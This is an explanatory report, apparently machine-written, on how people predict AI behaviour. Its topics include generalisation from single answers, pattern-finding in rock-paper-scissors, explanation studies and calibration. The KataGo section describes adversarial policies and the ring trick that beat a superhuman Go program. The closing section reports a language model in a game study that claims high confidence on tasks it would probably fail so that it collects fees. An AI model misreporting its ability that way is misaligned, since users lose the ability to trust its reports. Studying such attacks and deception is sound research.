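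Researchers could use CSIS's method of varying the briefing to separate the effect of the opponent's behaviour from the effect of believing that it is a machine. They could tell half of the groups facing the AI that they are facing people, and half of the groups facing people that they are facing an AI. The organisers would have to release every reply after the same delay, because ChatGPT's speed could otherwise reveal that it is the opponent.

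The organisers could return to the moment after the boarding attempt and have the AI reply many times. If it sends armed vessels in 70% of these reruns, the best possible forecast is 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A player who said 70% and saw no vessels would not have made a mistake. Repeating the test with humans would need several separate teams, because a team would remember its first reply.

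Second, one game contains too few events to measure a player's accuracy. If fifteen players answer four yes/no questions in each of five turns, they produce 300 forecasts but only 20 outcomes, because everyone is predicting the same moves. For a player who is right 65% of the time, 20 outcomes leave a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Cutting that to 5 points would take about 350 outcomes, or 18 games, and more in practice because the moves within a game are related. The AI's version and instructions should stay the same across all the games. League and Dawson add that repeating games with one model measures that model precisely but does not reveal its biases, so any general claim about AI players would also need several models.

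Eighteen games with senior officers would be expensive, but a US Marine Corps online tournament may provide a larger source of data. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the tournament is due to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play against an AI, made by the company Strategy Robot, that adjusts its strategy during the game. A language model will help them review their decisions afterwards, and the top performers will win prizes. If the organisers also collected a few sealed probability estimates from players before the AI's moves, they could find out whether players get better at predicting an adaptive opponent with practice or only feel that they do.

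## Choosing what to observe before making a forecast

A person can learn about an AI by practicing with it, by studying examples that someone else has selected, or by setting up a test for which competing ideas about the AI predict different results. Each method improves some forecasts and does little for others.

| Exposure | What it teaches | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the AI usually behaves in situations the person happens to create | Behaviour in situations that rarely come up |
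| Selected examples | What the AI did in the cases shown, which may include rare ones | How typical those cases are, and where an ability stops |
| A test that separates hypotheses | Which of the listed explanations predicts better | How often the tested situation arises, and any explanation nobody listed |

### Generalising from a single answer

People rarely see an AI handle the exact case they need to forecast, so they watch it do something else and generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of generalisation. They use the term *human generalisation function* for how a person's belief that a language model will get one question right depends on its answer to another.

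In their survey, a participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as maths, law and literature, and the survey didn't name any model. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and favoured those pairs in the main survey. As a result, the 18,972 responses they collected are better evidence about influential examples than about typical ones.

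People were more likely to revise their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. For randomly chosen pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. People seem to reason partly from difficulty. If a model fails an easy question, they expect it to fail a hard one too, but they infer little from its success on the easy question.

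Expecting a second right answer because the first was right can fail badly with a language model, though it is a sensible way to judge a person. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It also tracked one footballer through several position swaps but failed a nearly identical puzzle about a teammate. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the next one would be right.

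Generalising like this can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If that user gives it equal numbers of all three types of question, it gets 67% right. The first model's user sees that it can do only arithmetic and asks it only arithmetic questions, so it gets 100% right.

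To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers compared the models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. If b is the believed chance of a correct answer, and y is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The researchers then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. Each value of α suits a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a user with a 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. For a user with a 99% threshold, the order reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca.

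That reversal is real but small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people believed in answers that turned out wrong, and the figures imply that this belief averaged a little over 60% for both models. It is more worrying that people would have thought either model's wrong answers were more likely right than wrong. These beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer. All eight models are also old now, and newer models make fewer mistakes and may make different ones, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

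Later work suggests that people still generalise about AI much as they would about a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of a generative AI's choices were closer to humans' choices than to the AI's. The paper also describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans would be hard for a language model. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, and still expected this after seeing contrary evidence.

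It is also hard to guess which observations will carry over to a new situation. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) measured language models' attitudes to risk with survey questions and with choices between lotteries, then looked at how risky their advice was in realistic dilemmas. The survey answers predicted the advice, but the lottery choices didn't. A forecaster who trusts choices more than self-reports would probably have relied on the lotteries. Neither measure predicted how risky people's advice was, so studying humans wouldn't have shown the forecaster which measure to use.

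### What players learn from ordinary play

People might correct these first impressions with more experience. *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is* (Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu, 2022) studied 20 students with little knowledge of AI as they played a drawing game called iNNk. One player draws a secret word and a partner has to guess it before an AI does, so the pair needs drawings that a human understands and the AI does not. Each pair played three matches of at least six 30-second rounds, talking aloud as they played.

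Some pairs started from what they already knew about databases or pattern recognition, and others from what happened in the game. They also differed in how they used new information. One pair built each experiment on the last. They decided that the AI used a drawing's overall shape, so they tried drawing upside down, changing the style and adding extra shapes, and concluded that the AI reads drawings the right way up.

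Another pair first thought that the AI recognised simple, iconic shapes. In the next match they dropped this idea and wondered whether it looked only at the centre of the canvas, then considered the corners. They finally decided that it could predict what they would draw and learn their strategies. They came to see the AI as more powerful without settling which parts of a drawing it used. The researchers had trained the AI on 40 million drawings, so it may have recognised half-finished sketches because many people start drawing a motorcycle the same way.

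The study did not measure whose mental models were more accurate, so it can't show that the systematic pair learned more. The researchers also gave players an unusual push to explore by asking each pair not to repeat a strategy in the next match if they thought it had worked. In ordinary use, most people would keep doing what works and learn little about how the AI responds to anything else.

Other studies of games also suggest that time spent playing is not enough to build an accurate mental model. Villareale and colleagues cite a study by Gero et al. (2020) of a cooperative word-guessing game, in which playing more games did not make people's models more accurate. Players who won more often had more accurate models, but those models could have helped them win. Villareale and colleagues also cite Bansal et al., who found that people work better with an AI when the boundary between its successes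 and its errors is simple.

How people explain a failure may also affect what they learn about an AI. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Villareale and Zhu, 2021) describes a study of Hey Robot, a game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a particular word. Some players blamed failures on the speaker's poor understanding and kept asking questions that made sense to themselves. Others thought they could have asked differently, and they tended to learn more about how the speaker worked. For example, players who suspected that it responded to keywords tried to get it to say "Jurassic Park" by asking which film Richard Attenborough was in during the '90s. The results are preliminary, but the difference is plausible because a player who blames the AI has no reason to try a different question.

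*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theory paper, argues that people can keep misjudging an AI's ability despite repeated use and feedback. They can overestimate or underestimate it. Impressive benchmark results may lead people to expect too much on untested tasks, while in an earlier experiment, people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when it had beaten a human forecaster.

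### Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough that researchers can give an opponent an exact pattern and see whether people find it, whereas in most games it is hard to say what a player should have learned. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), people played against programs that followed such patterns. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data from 218 of them, who each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. Each program followed its pattern 90% of the time, so a player who knew the pattern could win about 90% of rounds, compared with 33% for someone playing at random.

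| What the program's next move depended on | Example | Players' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One previous move, its own or the player's (four programs) | Plays whatever beats its own last move | 57.9–66.5% |
| Its last result (two programs) | Repeats its move after a win, switches to the move that beats it after a loss, and to the move that loses to it after a tie | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| Its last result and how it had last changed its move (one program) | A separate rule for each of nine combinations | 34.1% |

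People did well against the four simple programs. They won only slightly more often than chance against the two that responded to wins, losses and ties, and no more often than chance against the most complicated one.

The players had plenty of evidence. If wins, losses and ties were about equally common, a player saw each of the three rules roughly 100 times. Even the nine rules of the hardest program would have come up about 33 times each. A player who wrote down what the program did after each of its losses would have found the rule quickly. Players apparently didn't think to sort the rounds that way, or couldn't do it in their heads.

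Cross and colleagues tried to find out which by studying an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The agent proposes explanations of its opponent in words, checks them against the opponent's moves and plays accordingly. It succeeded and failed against mostly the same programs as people did. When the researchers told it the opponent's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven programs. It did nearly as well when it had to choose the strategy from a list of all seven. Its main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right explanation.

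Letting the agent consider more explanations at once barely helped, and making its guesses more random hurt its performance. A hint to watch whether the opponent's changes of move depended on the last result raised its win rates against the two result-dependent programs to 67% and 72%. Nobody has yet tested these hints on people, and the agent is an imperfect stand-in for them. It struggled against a program that copied the player's last move, which people beat easily. Still, the result suggests an easy exercise for people to try before playing, which is to list everything the opponent's next move might depend on.

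Newer AI systems find such patterns faster than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with several language models in the same 300-round game. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against programs with fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People's win rates eventually reached a similar level.

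The researchers also searched for short computer programs that could predict each player's moves. The simplest program that predicted people well recorded which moves had worked in which situations and counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which moves tended to follow which. These programs describe the players' choices well but may not match how anyone thinks. The program for people also describes an average person, so an expert might track more.

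An opponent may also be learning the person's habits. In a second experiment, Brockbank and Vul's programs exploited patterns in the players' own moves. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* describes people playing 300 rounds against eight such programs. People managed to change simple habits, such as often switching from rock to paper, but were much worse at changing more complicated ones. A forecaster facing an adaptive AI may therefore need to record their own moves as carefully as the AI's.

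### How a search found KataGo's weakness

KataGo, released in 2019, is a program that plays Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human in normal play, and many professionals and enthusiasts had practised against it and used it to analyse games. Anyone forecasting from that experience would have given a human opponent almost no chance.

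In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program to beat the Go program KataGo by playing against fixed copies of it. The attacker could see how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but not the network's internal numbers. At first it played almost at random against early, weak versions of KataGo, and it moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

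The first attacker beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. The researchers then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped just one move before the capture.

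KataGo can look further ahead by spending more search steps on each move. With 4,096 steps, it plays well beyond human strength, yet the second attacker won 97.3% of games against it. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. But even amateurs could beat the attacker.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked version of KataGo. He even won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other people have since beaten several top Go programs in the same way.

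Three years of ordinary play had shown how strong KataGo was but had apparently not exposed the ring weakness. A deliberate search found it, and a human then learned it from a small set of well-chosen games. Suppose someone who knew only KataGo's usual record had forecast a 99% chance that it would win each game against this player. If the player won 90% of the games, the forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.88, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time.

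KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding ring positions to its training games. This worked against the original attacker, but not against attackers that the researchers trained further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two other repairs and later versions of this one.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate | KataGo's search steps per move |
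|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version from May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 | 91%, with a different trick | 512 |
| The same, December 2023 | 65%, with a ring | 4,096 |
| The same, May 2024 | 56%, with a ring | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 81% | 512 |
| The same | 42%, by another attacker | 65,536 |
| A Go program with a different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

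The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker's 81% win rate in the fifth row fell to 4% when the defended program used 4,096 steps. But none of the repaired systems held up against every new attacker. Most of the successful attacks still used some kind of ring, and human experts could carry out several of them by hand. Someone who had only watched a repaired KataGo beat the old attacker every time could easily have concluded that the problem was gone.

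A person facing an opaque counterpart usually can't run thousands of games against a copy of it, but may be able to search a similar system for weaknesses. Without further training, the attacker trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another Go program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. The human expert, who understood the idea behind the attack, could beat Leela Zero too. A weakness found in one system is therefore worth testing for in another, but it doesn't reliably predict how the other system will play.

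A search also gives little evidence of how often a weakness will matter. For example, knowing about the ring trick barely changes the forecast for a game between KataGo and someone who has never heard of the trick.

### Can feedback fix overconfidence?

Someone who has observed the right things may still put too much confidence in their forecast. There is little good evidence that showing people how their forecasts turned out corrects this. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which neither feedback on outcomes nor scoring rules such as the Brier score improved calibration. Many training programmes have instead combined expert teaching with personal feedback. These programmes are expensive, and a trainer may need 100 or more judgments from one person to measure their overconfidence.

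The paper tested a method that needs fewer resources, with 300 people who had no experience of the task. They looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first made 100 judgments, learning the right answer after each one. They then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, seeing its prediction after making their own. Finally, they judged 120 new images without the AI or any feedback, and a better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

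Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "not blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect, while the other groups' errors stayed about the same. By the end, all three groups classified cells more accurately, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, with no clear difference between them. At the start, almost half of participants' answers were within ten points of 0% or 100%. The group that saw cautious probabilities gave fewer of these extreme answers.

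The effect on a Brier score is easy to work out. When half of the cases are positive, as here, the score is roughly

0.25 + calibration error − resolution

where *resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate positive cases from negative ones. In the group that improved, resolution rose from 0.058 to 0.068. The Brier score therefore went from about 0.255 to about 0.223. At the start, these participants were right about 70% of the time but scored no better than someone who said 50% for every cell.

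The participants may have learned only to be less certain. That would help most people on this task, but it could hurt someone who was already cautious. They were also judging cells, and nobody has shown that the same training helps people forecast an AI's behaviour. Li et al. (2025), another study the paper cites, found that working with an AI shifted people's confidence towards the AI's average confidence, which made calibration worse for the overconfident majority. Watching a very confident AI may be bad training for forecasters, even when the AI is usually right.

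Keeping score is still useful, because without a record a forecaster can't find out that events they call 90% likely happen only 70% of the time. But the null results suggest that glancing at each outcome as it arrives won't correct this overconfidence. The forecaster probably has to collect a few dozen forecasts, compare stated confidence with results, and deliberately lower the next set of probabilities.

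### Picking a case on which the hypotheses disagree

An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if they predict different things. A forecaster can use this to plan what to observe:

1. List rival hypotheses about what drives the AI's behaviour. The AI's last move, the person's last move, the last result, the time left and the wording of a message are all worth considering. Leave some probability for "something else".
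2. Write down what each hypothesis predicts in several possible situations.
3. Choose a situation in which the predictions differ a lot and a wrong guess would be cheap.
4. Combine the predictions into one forecast and record it, along with the baseline rule's forecast.
5. Create the situation and observe what the AI does.
6. Score the forecast, update the probabilities of the hypotheses, and repeat.

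Suppose a supplier negotiates regularly with a retailer's chatbot. The supplier has always made a small concession in each round, and the chatbot has usually raised its offer afterward. For simplicity, the supplier considers only two hypotheses and thinks them equally likely. Either the chatbot raises its offer as time passes, or it mirrors the supplier's concessions.

If the supplier keeps making concessions, the chance that the chatbot raises its offer is 90% under the clock hypothesis and 80% under the mirroring hypothesis. If the supplier repeats the same price instead, the chance is still 90% under the clock hypothesis but only 20% under the mirroring hypothesis, so the combined forecast is 55%. The table shows how each observation would change the supplier's belief in the clock hypothesis, using the same Bayesian update as in the earlier negotiation example. The last column gives the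 expected Brier score for a later forecast of whether the chatbot will raise its offer when the supplier repeats a price.

| What the supplier does first | Belief in the clock after a raise | Belief in the clock after no raise | Expected Brier score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 50% | 0.248 |
| Makes another concession | 53% | 33% | 0.245 |
| Repeats the price | 82% | 11% | 0.187 |

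Repeating the price once improves the later forecast much more than another round of ordinary bargaining, which hardly helps. If the chatbot raises its offer after a repeated price, the supplier's belief in the clock rises to 82%. Ten more concessions, each followed by a raise, would bring it to only 76%. Those ten raises would probably feel more convincing, though, because the chatbot would have done what the supplier expected ten times in a row.

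The answer depends on which hypotheses the supplier considers. If the chatbot raises its offer whenever a message mentions a competitor, and neither hypothesis accounts for this, one test could make the supplier confident in a wrong explanation. A run of results that were unlikely under both hypotheses would be a sign that another explanation is missing. The supplier should also repeat the test before relying on it in a large deal, in case the first reply was a fluke.

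Tests also carry risks. Repeating a price might end the negotiation, and an adaptive AI could respond to it as a change in the supplier's strategy. A small order is a good place to try the test if the chatbot handles small and large orders the same way, which the supplier would also have to check.

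## Using explanations of an AI's past decisions

A test like the supplier's takes time and can lose a deal. Asking the AI for its reasons is much easier, and a chatbot will nearly always give some. A *self-explanation* is the reasons a language model states for its own answer or action. Other explanations come from separate software that, for example, highlights the words that most influenced a decision. Either kind can help a person predict the AI's next move, but it can also make the person feel better informed without improving their predictions.

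In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's belief that they understand how something works more deeply than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower than at the start. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake a functional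 understanding of a device for a structural one.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to write explanations, whereas a person dealing with an AI usually reads them. Reading may be riskier because it doesn't force people to notice gaps in their understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone else explains. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, this overestimation could also grow when people trust a source's authority or mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one.

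Suppose a retailer's chatbot refuses a supplier's higher price and writes, "Our budget for this category is fixed until the end of the quarter." The supplier can't tell from this sentence what would have changed the decision, and ChatGPT's rationales when it played Russia had the same limitation. The reason still feels like understanding because it makes sense of the refusal.

### Highlighted words and similar cases

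Hase and Bansal, whose forward and counterfactual tests were described earlier, collected 2,166 predictions from participants using five kinds of explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to simulation accuracy, with the same predictions grouped once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Explanation | What the participant sees | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
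|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The words or facts that pushed the decision each way, with weights | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A condition under which the output will very probably stay the same | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that flips the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
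| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on income records and Prototype's in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even these could be due to chance, because each grouping contains ten comparisons. The margins of error were mostly eight to eleven points, so the study may have missed small gains from some of the other explanations.

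Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. LIME had the highest average rating on both kinds of data, but it raised accuracy by eleven points on income records (rated 5.4 out of 7) and by only one point on film reviews (rated 4.8). Prototype had the lowest rating on income records.

An explanation might help people predict a system's output in some cases and not in others. In one case, the system classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants predicted its output for an edited version that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the "funny moment". LIME had attributed the positive classification mostly to "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Five of six responses from people using LIME or Prototype were correct, up from three of six without explanations.

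The system also classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the system classified it as negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited version. Only 7 of 13 responses to this case were right. An explanation can correctly identify something that was enough to produce a decision without showing what would reverse it.

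People might learn more if they could experiment with the system. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 people do this with software that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed how the software would classify a review, then edited the text to make the software less confident and saw its output change within seconds. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the output for about 225 different texts. Most groups also saw highlighted words while practising, but nobody saw them on the ten test reviews.

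None of the explanations reliably improved simulation accuracy. Each group guessed between 53% and 61% of the verdicts correctly, where chance is 50%. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because participants could test their ideas and get immediate feedback.

Some explanations did make people better at changing the verdict. The best came from a simple word-weighting program that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, the more complex of their two systems. People who practised with its highlights and a list of 40 telltale words flipped BERT's verdict on 31.6% of the test reviews, against 12.4% for people who had no explanations. Yet they correctly guessed only 55.7% of BERT's verdicts, against 57.1% for the group without explanations. A person can flip a verdict by knowing just a few words that push the software in one direction, but has to judge how all the words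 in a review add up to predict one. Similarly, a seller might learn that mentioning a rival bidder raises an AI buyer's offers and still have little idea what the next offer will be.

### GPT-4's explanations of its own answers

The systems in those studies could not describe their reasons in conversation. Hong and Roth tested self-explanations from GPT-4 on 28 university student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. Participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation when making predictions. The explanations were either step-by-step reasoning or justifications written after the answer.

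Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table shows accuracy by type of follow-up question, with 100 predictions of each type per phase.

| Type of follow-up question | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed quantity word | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background fact | A question about an animal as a pet now mentions that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
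| Changed key term | "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Changed premise | Would Mount Fuji stick out of the sea if the sea were 4,000 metres higher? | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by Llama-3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |

The largest gain is six more correct predictions out of 100, which could easily be luck. The overall gain is about 14 predictions out of 700, or two percentage points. The margin of error on such a difference would be about five points even if every prediction were independent. (The last column averages 63.6%, slightly more than the paper's overall figure.)

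The results on questions with a changed premise are the most troubling. Before reading the explanations, participants did worse than chance on these questions, which means their mental models of GPT-4 misled them. After reading the explanations, they still got only 40% right.

Participants also wrote why they made each prediction, which gives some idea of when explanations helped. They did best when an explanation included a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant reasoned that if students have to be eligible, few are guaranteed lunch, and used this to predict the next answer.

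An explanation was less useful when the follow-up changed something the explanation didn't mention. GPT-4 had made one answer depend on whether "all conditions align", so a participant facing a follow-up with a different condition couldn't tell whether the answer still held. Persuasive details could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, although the comparison did not determine its answer.

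Hong and Roth view their results more favourably, concluding that self-explanations can help people understand a model's behaviour even if the explanations don't faithfully describe its reasoning. They rely partly on tests in which two other language models made the predictions. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and about 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. They also made both models less likely to predict that GPT-4 would repeat a wrong answer.

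However, these models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while people always had to choose. When GPT-3.5 read GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, its accuracy rose by 22 to 33 points, depending on the type of question. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy changed by only −3 to +5 points, so most of the gain came from attempting more questions. The human result looks similar, since people became much more willing to commit themselves but were right only slightly more often.

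The study has other limits besides its small sample. The phase with explanations always came second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice or from thinking about the questions again. The confidence ratings also aren't probabilities, so any Brier score depends on how they are converted. If a rating of 1 means 50% and a rating of 5 means 100%, the averages correspond to 78% and 92% confidence, and the formula from earlier gives a score that worsens from 0.26 to 0.32. But if "extremely confident" means only 75%, the score stays at about 0.24. A repeat of the study should collect confidence as percentages and give some participants a second look at the questions without explanations.

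### Faithful explanations and useful ones

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. Researchers have often tested it by planting a cue in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that such cues influence newer models less often, which leaves fewer and fewer cases to measure. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful.

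Mayne and colleagues propose treating an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five language models then predicted each model's answer for a real case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

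gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% adds 6 of a possible 20 points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points, for models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gains were smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6% on average.

For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

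On average, though, this is decent evidence that self-explanations contain something useful for prediction, and weaker evidence that they describe how the model reached its decision. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign of self-knowledge, and they may be right, but explanations from a model that could only infer another model's reasons provided most of the benefit.

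*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern. Three small models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question on the same passage. Seeing Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-5 mini's predictions by 24 points for Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points for the other two models. The reasoning probably helped mainly because it contained facts about the passage that all three models had to use.

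The study also tested whether smoother writing makes an explanation more useful. Software picked out the sentence in the passage that had most influenced an answer and reported it in a fixed template. These explanations raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o mini turned the same kind of evidence into a single fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points, perhaps because the rewriting left out useful details.

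An unfaithful explanation can help people predict an AI's behaviour if it reliably accompanies that behaviour. For example, an AI house buyer might complain about the roof whenever it nears its spending limit. The roof doesn't affect its decisions, but a seller who has noticed the habit can predict from the complaint that the next offer will be the last.

A faithful explanation can also fail to help people predict a model's next answer. It may leave out a condition that matters in the next case, or that case may depend on the model's other beliefs. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model correctly explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the same model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a person also needs to know its estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Randomness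 limits prediction too. Qwen3-32B sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so always predicting its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 78%, compared with the 36% achieved using its explanations.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people, because language models made all the predictions in both of these studies. In the experiment with 28 volunteers, a language model agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

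### When the AI gains from being misread

The models in these experiments had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question whether faithfulness in such settings carries over to ones where a model may try to hide its reasoning. An AI buyer does have a reason to mislead, because a seller who overestimates the buyer's reluctance may accept a lower price.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a simple version of this problem. In each of two rounds, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI to attempt it. The AI's fee is less than the cost of doing the task herself, but she pays it even if the AI fails. The AI knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports either "high" or "low" to her. Suppose success is worth $100 to the user, doing the task herself costs $40 of effort, and the AI charges $10. She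 is then better off delegating if the AI's chance of success is above 70%, so she would like the AI to report honestly.

Honest reporting cannot last in this game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report. A bluff would then earn the AI a fee without harming its reputation, so an AI that cares only about fees would start to bluff.

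Once the user suspects bluffing, a failure can cost the AI its next fee. Let δ be the weight the AI puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. If one failure would end the user's trust but a success would not, always bluffing on hard tasks pays when

δ > (1 − δ) × chance of failure

With an 85% chance of failure, this means δ must be above 0.46. Below that, the AI still bluffs some of the time. If its reputation would survive a failure, it should bluff every time.

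Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the AI. They gave the model its true chance of success on every task, so it could not misreport through ignorance. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

Those two figures make its reports of low confidence much stronger evidence than its reports of high confidence. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, a report of high confidence raises the chance that the task is easy only from 50% to 64% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.56)), while a report of low confidence raises the chance that it is hard from 50% to about 96%. A person facing an AI like this should give more weight to statements that go against its own interest. In theory there is an exception, because an AI may understate its confidence when the user already believes that most such systems are dishonest.

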